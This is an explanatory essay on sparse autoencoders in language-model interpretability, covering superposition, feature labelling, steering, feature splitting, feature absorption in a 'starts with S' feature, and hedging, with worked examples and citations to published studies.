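# Feature splitting, absorption and run-to-run variation in sparse autoencoders, and what they mean for concept labels

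## How a sparse autoencoder produces named features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components, called features, from a large set called a dictionary. Each feature is active on some kinds of text and zero on the rest, and a person or another language model gives it a short label after looking at the text that activates it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and reported features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and deception. Readers may draw conclusions about the model from a label like "deception", but how far those conclusions hold depends on how the feature came to exist.

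### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. This list, called the activation, can be treated as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number.

The individual numbers in an activation seldom correspond to a single concept. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in the activation space, and each direction may involve many neurons. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate the hypothesis with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms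 Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Under the hypothesis, the activation for this headline is roughly a weighted sum of the directions for the few concepts that apply, such as "tennis" and "championship match".

A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model deals with more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. This is possible because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. They trained tiny networks to represent five input properties with two numbers. The network kept only the two most important properties when the properties were usually present together, but it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

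Rarity matters because overlapping directions interfere with each other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which two properties share one number. The first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so 1 means only the first is present and −1 means only the second is. If both are present, the number is 0, just as when neither is, and both are lost. But if each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, they occur together on only one input in 10,000, and a decoder that sets negative values to 0 recovers about 99% of the variance of each property, compared with at most 50% for a purely linear decoder.

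These are still hypotheses about large trained models. Shi and colleagues also review evidence that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this in two steps. The encoder computes an activation for each feature *i* from the model's activation *x*:

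$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the model's activation by adding up the active features, each along its own decoder direction *d*:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms. With decoder directions of length one, it is

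$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that increases with total feature activation, so the solutions with the lowest loss use few features at a time. The analyst chooses λ, which sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The penalty also pushes active features to be weaker than they should be. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK variant keeps the *k* largest feature activations on each token, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. The analyst can then set the number of active features directly instead of indirectly through λ.

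In a made-up example with two-number activations, the decoder direction for "tennis" is (1, 0) and the one for "championship match" is (0.6, 0.8). A headline with two units of tennis and one of championship has the activation (2.6, 0.8). An encoder with *w* = (1, −0.75) for tennis and (0, 1.25) for championship, and no biases, returns 2 and 1. The reconstruction is perfect, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is only the sparsity penalty, 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3.

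If the autoencoder instead uses TopK with *k* = 1, only the tennis feature stays active, so the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the squared error is 1. The championship feature is zero even though its direction is fully present in the activation.

Suppose the dictionary has room for a third feature, pointing along (2.6, 0.8). This feature can rebuild the headline by itself, with an activation of about 2.72. The penalty is then 0.272, less than 0.3, and under TopK with *k* = 1 the error disappears. If tennis finals are common in the training text, training therefore favors a "tennis final" feature, and the general tennis feature stops activating on finals. The features changed because the dictionary size and sparsity level changed, while the model stayed the same.

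### What the analyst chooses

Published dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. A larger dictionary may replace one feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

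The sparsity level varies as well. In the Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o with *k* fixed at 64. The training text is also a deliberate choice. The researchers first trained this SAE on a sample of the base model's training text, then continued on chat-formatted conversations because they wanted to study the chat model.

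How many of a trained dictionary's features activate depends on the text it is run on. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran ten million tokens of web text through a 131,000-feature dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and on average 15% of the features in each layer never activated. On text closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never activated.

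Researchers also choose which layer of the model to train the SAE on. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the network because they expected to find abstract features there, while Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. The last choice is the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. The seed has no scientific meaning, but two seeds can yield partly different features.

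Templeton and colleagues say they have no gold standard for judging a dictionary, so they use the training loss as a stand-in when choosing settings. The loss alone is not enough to identify the right settings. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token would reconstruct everything perfectly, because it would have a direction for every possible activation, but would reveal no structure.

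### From active examples to a label

An SAE produces numbered features, which are named afterwards. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, a language model receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each on which a feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of the feature. A second step tests whether a model given only that description can pick out which passages in a new set activate the feature.

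A feature's label depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to give crisp labels that fit those examples but miss much of the feature's other activity, while sampling evenly across all strengths can give labels too vague to be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compromises by using up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. It tests the labels on separate articles, including passages where the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an AI agent propose rival labels and write prompts to distinguish between them, which produced better labels than writing them in one pass.

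Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features, including one labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", with passages from the 20 strongest activations. When they had another model grade about a thousand of the bridge feature's activations for relevance, the strong ones fitted the label very well, but the weak ones often did not. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical set of reading notes, observes that the grader judged the bridge irrelevant to the median passage where the feature is active. The critic estimates by eye from a graph that less than a tenth of the activations deserve the name. Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in a feature they labelled "Arabic script": 25% of the tokens were Arabic when it was barely active, and 98% when it was strongly active. Such labels can be defended on the grounds that strong activations have the most influence on the model's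 output. That is reasonable if the label is meant to describe influence, but less reassuring if someone plans to treat any activity as a detection of the concept.

Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" scores highly for it on a common automated test.

A harder problem is that people find patterns in the top examples for most directions, even random ones. Shi and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% of those for random directions, and only 14% of random sets of sentences. So a convincing label is weak evidence that the direction it describes is special to the model.

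All these tests start from passages where a feature is active, so they don't measure recall, the share of a concept's instances on which the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues report that recall was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept.

### Steering

A feature's label is better supported if changing the feature's activation changes the model's output in a way that matches the label. In steering, the experimenter changes a feature's activation from *f* to a chosen value *c* while the model runs, which adds (*c* − *f*) times the feature's decoder direction to the model's activation. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set the code-error feature to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for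 correct code. At a large negative value, the model predicted the output that a buggy program would have given without the bug.

This is better evidence than a label alone, because the label came from text where the feature was active and the intervention was made on text where the feature was inactive. But ten times the maximum is far outside the range seen in normal use. Paulo and colleagues add that a strong enough intervention can always produce an output that is easy to describe, and they recommend comparing interventions of equal strength. Setting a feature to zero on text where it is naturally active is a less extreme test. When Bricken and colleagues did this with the Arabic feature, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse.

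### Deciding whether two features are the same

To check whether a feature still appears when the settings change, researchers need a rule for recognising it in another dictionary. The usual rule compares decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) count two features as a match if their similarity is 0.7 or above.

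One can also run both dictionaries on the same text and correlate their features' activations. This works even between different models, whose directions are not comparable. Bricken and colleagues trained a second small model from a different random seed and found that it also had an Arabic-script feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that features in dictionaries with perfect reconstruction can have identical directions yet never be active together, or have perpendicular directions yet always be active together. The tennis example comes close to the first case. The "tennis" and "tennis final" directions have a cosine of about 0.96, well above the 0.7 threshold for a match, but with *k* = 1 the two features are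 never active on the same headline.

Comparing whole dictionaries also requires pairing their features, because an SAE lists its features in arbitrary order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pair each feature with its nearest neighbour, so two features may share a partner. They report that the two methods match nearly the same features in their data. Neither method shows that matched features have the same effect on the model's output, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many pairs have the same effect alongside how many have similar directions.

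### Features and represented properties

Researchers use the word "feature" for two different things. Elhage and colleagues mean something the network itself encodes, though they say they have no fully satisfactory definition of it. Templeton and colleagues mean a unit of the SAE. Suvorikova and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, call the unit a "latent" instead, because the method is supposed to establish whether it corresponds to anything in the model. The same distinction can also be made by using "feature" for a learned unit of an SAE, which has a direction and an activation on each token, and "represented property" for something the model encodes, whether or not any SAE has a feature for it.

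Either can occur without the other. Bricken and colleagues note that an SAE could in principle pick up regularities of the text that play no part in how the model works, which is why they checked effects on the output. Conversely, the championship component in the worked example was fully present in the activation while its feature was zero. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

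A feature's label would be ambiguous even if the feature tracked a property perfectly. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into their deception features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. If the analyst could have obtained a different list of features by changing the dictionary size, sparsity level, training text, layer or seed, it is also unclear how much of what a label such as "deception" or "planning" describes belongs to the model and how much to one particular analysis of it. When such a feature stays at zero, the model may not have that state, or the dictionary may be unable to register it.

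## How one feature becomes several in a larger dictionary

The term "feature splitting" dates from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes, all with the same sparsity penalty, on a one-layer language model. This let them follow one subject from a small dictionary to a large one. Their clearest case was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data, such as an email attachment, using only letters, digits and the symbols + and /.

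### From one base64 feature to many

The dictionary with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three, one activated more on letters and another on digits. Bricken and colleagues found that the two made largely the same next tokens more likely, but the digit feature raised the probability of further digits much less. They think the cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It has a token for "89", so it never splits "89" into "8" and "9". A single-digit token is therefore a sign that the next character is not a digit, even in a random string. The split between letters and digits matches a real difference in what the model should predict.

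The remaining feature followed no obvious rule. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This first suggested that the feature activates on base64 that encodes ordinary text (ASCII) and not on base64 that encodes other data. Base64 decodes in groups of four characters, and a passage may begin in the middle of a group. The researchers therefore searched each of a feature's top-activating passages for the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. The top passages for the unexplained feature contained readable text, and those for the letter and digit features contained none. It is more surprising that such a small model distinguishes between kinds of base64 than that it represents base64 at all.

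In 2024, Templeton and colleagues also found splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionary of 1 million features had one "San Francisco" feature, the 4-million dictionary had two, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven. The San Francisco features in the larger dictionaries had similar directions but more specific subjects. These dictionaries also had features with no counterpart in the smallest one. Both had a group of earthquake features, for example, but none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary were about earthquakes.

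### Splitting and merging

Researchers train each dictionary separately, so no feature literally turns into others. They infer splitting from how similar the features are. Bricken and colleagues compared two features' activations on only the tokens where one of them was active, repeated this for the other, and kept the higher score. A narrow feature can therefore match a broad one even if it is active on only a small share of the broad one's tokens. They drew a link between two features if the score was above about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the graph small enough to read.

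They applied this to features for mathematics and physics. The smallest dictionary had three features for words in technical writing. In the larger dictionaries, these were replaced by features for narrower topics and by separate features for "the" and "a", which precede slightly different phrases. Some features in a larger dictionary were linked to several in the smaller one, so the links did not form a tree. This can happen whenever two dictionaries divide the same text differently. If the smaller one divides it by subject and the larger one by grammatical role, each feature in the larger one may overlap with several in the smaller one.

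The narrower features also had narrower effects on the model's predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the 16,384-feature dictionary, a version for machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for abstract algebra and topology did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

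### Are the narrower features closer to the truth?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which they called the "true features", that the method would return with an unlimited dictionary. On this view, the model represents many closely related properties along neighbouring directions because they have similar effects on its output. For example, full stops in different contexts would all make a space and a capital letter more likely. A dictionary too small to list all these properties has one feature that represents roughly the same group less precisely.

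If this conjecture is right, the choice of dictionary size matters less than it seems to, because a small dictionary summarizes a large one. It would also explain why many features in the small dictionaries were active on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, and on nothing else. These features were odd because the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without using this layer's capacity. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found several "P" features for different contexts, each with its own effect on the output.

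Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, offered a competing explanation. If the model represents "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology" as separate properties with nearly perpendicular directions, the sparsity penalty favors single features for common combinations, as it did with "tennis final". A small dictionary might learn "the in mathematical prose", and a larger one "the in topology" and "the in abstract algebra". The larger dictionary's features would look like refinements, but they would be compounds of simpler, true features.

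Till adds that a compound feature, which represents two common properties together, can take the place of a feature for a rare property. Suppose A, B and C are perpendicular properties of strength 1, A and B are common, C is rare, and the dictionary has room for three features. Two features represent A and B separately, and the third can represent either C or "A and B together". Choosing the compound lowers the penalty each time A and B occur together from 2λ to about 1.41λ. Leaving out C adds a squared error of 1 each time C occurs, but saves a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.1, the compound gives the lower total loss if A and B occur together more than about 15 times as often as C. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a follow-up to Till's argument, reported compounds of this kind in trained SAEs.

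Bricken and colleagues had accepted that their penalty might favor compounds too much, but they also gave a reason why the model itself might need some. In a one-layer model, each feature adds a roughly fixed amount to the score of each possible next token. Suppose "Lagrangian" should get a boost after "the" in physics, but not after "the" elsewhere or after other words in physics. If "the" and "physics" contribute separately, each contribution must be zero because neither should boost "Lagrangian" alone, so the two together add no boost either. To boost "Lagrangian" only when both are present, the model has to represent the combination separately.

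I find neither account of the small dictionary as tidy as the word "summary" suggests.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that when an SAE has fewer features than there are underlying properties, it mixes parts of correlated properties, and that the mixing gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. The earthquake features are a further difficulty because the smaller dictionary seems to have left that subject out instead of summarising it.

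### Predictions that separate the two readings

Much of the original evidence fits both readings. Both predict clusters of similar directions and more specific features in larger dictionaries. The narrower effects on output also fit both, because a compound of "the" and "topology" would make "quotient" more likely too.

Till suggested training a second SAE with an extra penalty on similar decoder directions. This should make reconstruction substantially worse if the true features lie close together. If they are nearly perpendicular, reconstruction should worsen only slightly, and the SAE should find properties that the ordinary one missed. A reader of Till's post tried a rough version on a one-layer model, with 8,192 features. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active features. This slightly supports Till's explanation, but it was one quick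 run, and the reader did not report whether the new features were the expected simple parts.

Another test is whether the direction for "the in mathematical prose" is approximately a weighted sum of the directions for "the" and "mathematical prose", as it should be if Till's reading is right. Later researchers decomposed a feature for Albert Einstein in a similar way. If the model represents the pair separately, there should be a remainder that the parts don't explain and that has its own effect on the next word.

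The readings also differ on what happens as the dictionary keeps growing. The conjecture of Bricken and colleagues implies that splitting eventually stops at the true features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the training objective does not guarantee this. Any activation that takes two features to rebuild offers the same saving as the "tennis final" example if it gets its own feature. With unlimited room, the best dictionary therefore has a separate feature for every distinct direction in the data, measured from a central point, except for activations too close to that point to be worth encoding. This is close to the uninformative dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about, so the true features should not be defined as those an unlimited dictionary would learn.

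Splitting can still level off when the data are simple. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets finer. It tests whether the count levels off in a network with 64 neurons, trained on three small logic tasks, where the number of meaningful features has a known limit. The number of features stopped growing as the dictionary expanded under a moderate sparsity penalty, but grew at every size tested under the weakest penalty. Peng and colleagues found broad features that disappear at middle sizes and return in larger dictionaries, so splitting in real models may not progress steadily with dictionary size.

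Dorrell also explains why a general feature and its special cases tend not to appear side by side. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, the pair is unstable under the training objective, and training replaces it with features that are not active together, such as one for each breed. Dorrell checked an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations of the predicted conditions among 3,700 features. Since training tends to split a general base64 feature whether or not the model has a general representation of base64, the feature's absence from the larger dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks one.

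Both readings assume there is a list of separate properties to find, which Bricken and colleagues doubted. Some properties may vary continuously, so the "correct number" of features may not exist. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the SAE divided the circle into shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly. In one simulation, a single continuous property used so many features that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million properties. They leave open whether this happens in real models, partly because the splitting stopped early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre.

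*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives some evidence that a single structure can be split among several features. In that study, individual features responded to small regions of structures such as the one for the days of the week, and only the whole group of features represented the full shape. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether one such feature is "true", because each covers only part of the structure.

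### When a split changes what a label refers to

A split does little harm if the narrower features together activate on the same inputs as the broad one. Someone who wants to know when the small model is processing base64 can monitor three features instead of one, and someone interested in San Francisco can monitor eleven. The analyst can recover the old feature, at least roughly, by grouping the new ones.

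A label can mislead when one of the narrower features keeps it. In the smallest dictionary, the "base64 feature" is active across the whole base64 string. In the next, Bricken and colleagues use the same name in their main case study for a feature that prefers letters and has regular gaps, because it is not active on single digits within the string. Their "Arabic script" feature has similar gaps. It was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. The researchers knew about the other features and could explain the gaps, but a reader with only the label would conclude that there was no Arabic there.

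In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) treat gaps of this kind as a harmful form of splitting, which they call feature absorption. They varied dictionary size and sparsity, and their results suggest that adjusting them is not enough to remove absorption.

Splitting can also leave only features that aren't worth labelling. Shi and colleagues describe a case in GPT-2 small where the SAE spread a binary property of word position over at least ten features, each active on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme. An analyst who inspected those features one at a time would be unlikely to discover the property.

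Templeton and colleagues raised the same concern about safety research. They warned that "messy feature splitting" could group fine-grained concepts about AI or dishonesty in different ways, and that this might change some of their results, though they had seen no evidence of it in their own work. Anyone who relies on a single "deception" feature still needs to know which other features in the dictionary cover the rest of the subject.

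## The "starts with S" feature that misses the word "short"

A feature for a word's first letter is easier to check than one for deception, because anyone can see what letter a word starts with, but nobody has a complete list of deceptive sentences. In *A Is for Absorption*, first posted in 2024 and presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Chanin et al. used first letters to find exactly where a feature with a convincing label fails.

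### A test with known answers

The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. Each test word was a single token, so the model received "short" as one unit rather than five letters. It did well on the task, so it must have learned the spelling of such tokens during training.

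They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the test word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds one direction separating, for example, words that start with S from all others. Unlike an SAE, it learns from labelled examples. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and ran all their tests on the remaining 20%. If the probe can identify the letter from an activation, the activation contains that information, and a feature for that letter should be active.

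The SAEs came mostly from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. For each letter, Chanin et al. picked the feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. One or two features usually stood out, but no SAE's letter features classified words as well as the probes did. In the sparsest SAEs, the features were rarely active on words that didn't start with their letter, but they were also inactive on many that did. The features in the least sparse SAEs were active on most words starting with their letter and on many others.

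### Where the letter went

Feature 6510 belongs to a 16,000-feature dictionary for layer 3, with 59 features active on an average token. It looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81 out of 1. In one sample prompt it was active on every S word except "short". The model can spell "short", and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, was active there instead.

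Feature 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the probe's, about a fifth of that of feature 6510. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as 6510 normally would.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Chanin et al. therefore zeroed each feature active on "short" in turn and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing feature 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6 points, while zeroing any other feature lowered it by well under 0.5. When they repeated the test after removing the S component from 1085's direction, zeroing 1085 made no significant difference, so its effect on the answer had come from the letter and not from the rest of what it represents about "short".

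This is feature absorption. The specific feature supplies the general direction on the tokens where it fires, and the general feature does not fire there. An analyst who looked only at feature 6510 would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the initial S.

An analyst can regroup the pieces of a harmless split, such as the separate features in another dictionary for words starting with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". But an analyst looking for features that detect the letter S would not think to check one labelled "short".

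These gaps may also explain why steering sometimes fails. Chanin et al. tried to change the model's answer by setting the feature for a word's first letter to zero and raising the feature for another letter to its usual level. The edit worked completely on some words and did nothing on others. If a word's own feature also encodes its first letter, the model still has that information after the letter feature is switched off, but the experiment did not isolate this as the cause.

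### Why the loss favors a gap

"Short" is one of many words that start with S, so "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child. Suppose the model represents them along perpendicular directions *p* and *c*, each of length one. The activation on "short" is then *p* + *c*.

As with Till's compound features, a single unit-length feature along *p* + *c* reconstructs this token as well as two separate features do, and it lowers the total activation from 2 to √2 (about 1.41).

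This saving takes no extra place in the dictionary, unlike the one for "tennis final". "Tennis" and "championship match" can each occur without the other, so a dictionary that adds a compound feature still needs both original features. But "short" always starts with S, so the compound can replace the "short" feature without making the dictionary worse on any other token.

Chanin et al. prove a version of this. They describe a family of solutions with a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

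$$w_1 = p - \delta c, \quad w_2 = c, \quad d_1 = p, \quad d_2 = c + \delta p$$

On an S word other than "short", the activation is *p*. Feature 1 has an activation of 1, feature 2 is silent, and the reconstruction is *p*. On "short", feature 1 has an activation of 1 − δ and feature 2 has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)*p* + *c* + δ*p*, which equals *p* + *c* whatever δ is. Only the penalty changes. Its average is

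$$\lambda \left[ P(\text{short}) \, (2 - \delta) + P(\text{other S words}) \right]$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, provided "short" occurs at all. Within this family, training that lowers the loss therefore moves towards full absorption.

The proof allows the decoder direction *d*₂ to grow longer than one, and a longer direction needs less activation, so the total activation on "short" falls from 2 to 1. With the length fixed at one, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ increases. The conclusion therefore holds, but the reduction is smaller.

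Chanin et al. found the same result in simulations, where they trained an SAE with four features on four perpendicular properties. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one property (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), absorption affected that pair but not the other two properties. Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, the parent feature's activation did not always fall to zero. With both properties at full strength, it was 0.22 instead of 1.

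Dropping the sparsity penalty does not prevent absorption. A TopK SAE can activate only a limited number of features, so covering parent and child with one feature leaves another free to reduce the error elsewhere. In a larger simulation, BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number on each token, also showed clear absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term of the loss is directly tied to the model's behavior. In the derivation above, that term is zero with or without absorption, so the gap comes entirely from the analyst's preference for few active features.

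### Why the label still looks right

Chanin et al. call such features "gerrymandered". An accurate label for feature 6510 would be something like "starts with S, except in 'short' and some other words". The exceptions depend on which words happen to have features of their own, not on any rule of spelling or meaning, so a second dictionary for the same model may have different exceptions.

A feature's top activating examples do not show its exceptions. Every top example for feature 6510 could be a word that starts with S, and a reader is unlikely to notice that "short" is missing. Testing a label on text where the feature is inactive helps only if that text includes an exception such as "short".

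*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) ran eight tests on more than 200 SAEs. Its version of the automated label test uses fourteen passages per feature, ten of which are random and will seldom contain one of the missing words. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, label scores generally improved while absorption got worse in almost every type of SAE. So the labels in a larger dictionary can fit the features' visible activity better even though the features miss more of what the labels describe.

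Reconstruction scores don't reveal absorption either, since an absorbed pair rebuilds the activation perfectly. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) similarly note that when SAEs are applied to models with some weights removed, an overall score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of the features behaving incorrectly.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin et al. first identified all the features that together detect words starting with a given letter, so that a harmless split into capitals and lowercase would not count as absorption. They then took the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these features. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that feature's direction overlapped at least slightly with the probe's. The absorption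 rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

They tested "hundreds" of SAEs and found absorption in every one. These included the Gemma Scope dictionaries and a smaller number that they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates were higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The rates varied widely from letter to letter and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

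Absorption is probably more common than the measured rate suggests, because the rate leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the parent direction. The measurement also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers. After that, the model has already copied the letter to the position where it gives its answer, so changing features at the original word has little effect.

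Karvonen and colleagues revised the measure to cover these cases. For each word, they calculate how much of the probe's direction comes from the letter's main features (*M*) and how much from other features (*A*). If the main features supply less than the model's activation contains, the word's score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. The final figure is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. When 6510 is silent on "short", *M* is zero and the score is 1. In the simulation where the parent feature had an activation of 0.22, the score would be about 0.78, but the original rate would not count that case at all.

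With the published settings, the revised measure counts any other active feature with a positive component along the probe's direction towards *A*, however small the component. The score may therefore include scattered overlap between features as well as real absorption, and it is not comparable with the original rate.

Both studies found less absorption when dictionaries were smaller or more features were active, which suggests two simple remedies. Each has problems.

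### Dictionaries that are too small

A smaller dictionary has less room for features such as "short", so its "starts with S" feature misses fewer words. But it mixes correlated properties more, a problem that *Feature Hedging* (Chanin et al.) calls hedging.

One of their simulations has a dictionary with a single feature. The parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with the child on 10%. A feature pointing exactly along the parent makes no error on the first group and a squared error of 1 on the second, which averages 0.10 over all inputs. Turning it about 17 degrees towards the child raises the error on the first group to about 0.08 but lowers the error on the second to about 0.44, so the average falls to 0.07. The best single feature for reconstruction is therefore a blend, even though the parent alone would be easier to interpret. Raising the sparsity penalty does not help, because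 the feature is active on the same inputs either way.

When two properties tend not to occur together, the blend includes a negative amount of the second. Hedging differs from absorption in that one property has no feature of its own and is mixed into the other's feature. In absorption, both properties have a feature, but the parent's fails to fire on some inputs that have the parent property.

To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained Gemma 2 2B dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features and continued training. If an old feature had been standing in for a missing one, its direction should shift once the missing one was added. The shift was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer features, but it was still greater than expected by chance in the largest.

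They also added a single feature to a dictionary of 8,192. The new feature came to respond to web-page code that loads style sheets. The existing feature that changed most was for "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in such code but also has other uses. Before the addition, the "rel" feature had partly represented style sheets, though its label would not have shown this.

### The wrong number of active features

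The other simple remedy is to let more features be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct number of active features, and that most public SAEs have too few.

They simulated activations with 50 properties, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with 11 active features recovered the properties exactly, and one with 18 still learned many of them correctly. In an SAE with five, every feature mixed its own property with positive amounts of those that tended to occur with it and negative amounts of those that tended not to. The researchers suggest that in a language model, a feature for French poetry might include a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

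The mixed dictionary also reconstructed the input better. With five active features allowed, its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the correct directions. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity level, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when too few active features are allowed, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Correcting the number later did not fully repair the features, but an SAE that started with too many active features did recover.

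Nobody knows the correct number of active features for a real language model, so the paper uses an indirect sign. Features that contain pieces of one another should have more similar directions, and in the simulation the average similarity between features was lowest at the correct number. In SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply below about 200 active features, and the best features for classification also appeared at around 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features. The one that contains feature 6510 has 59, though it covers a different layer and has a smaller dictionary.

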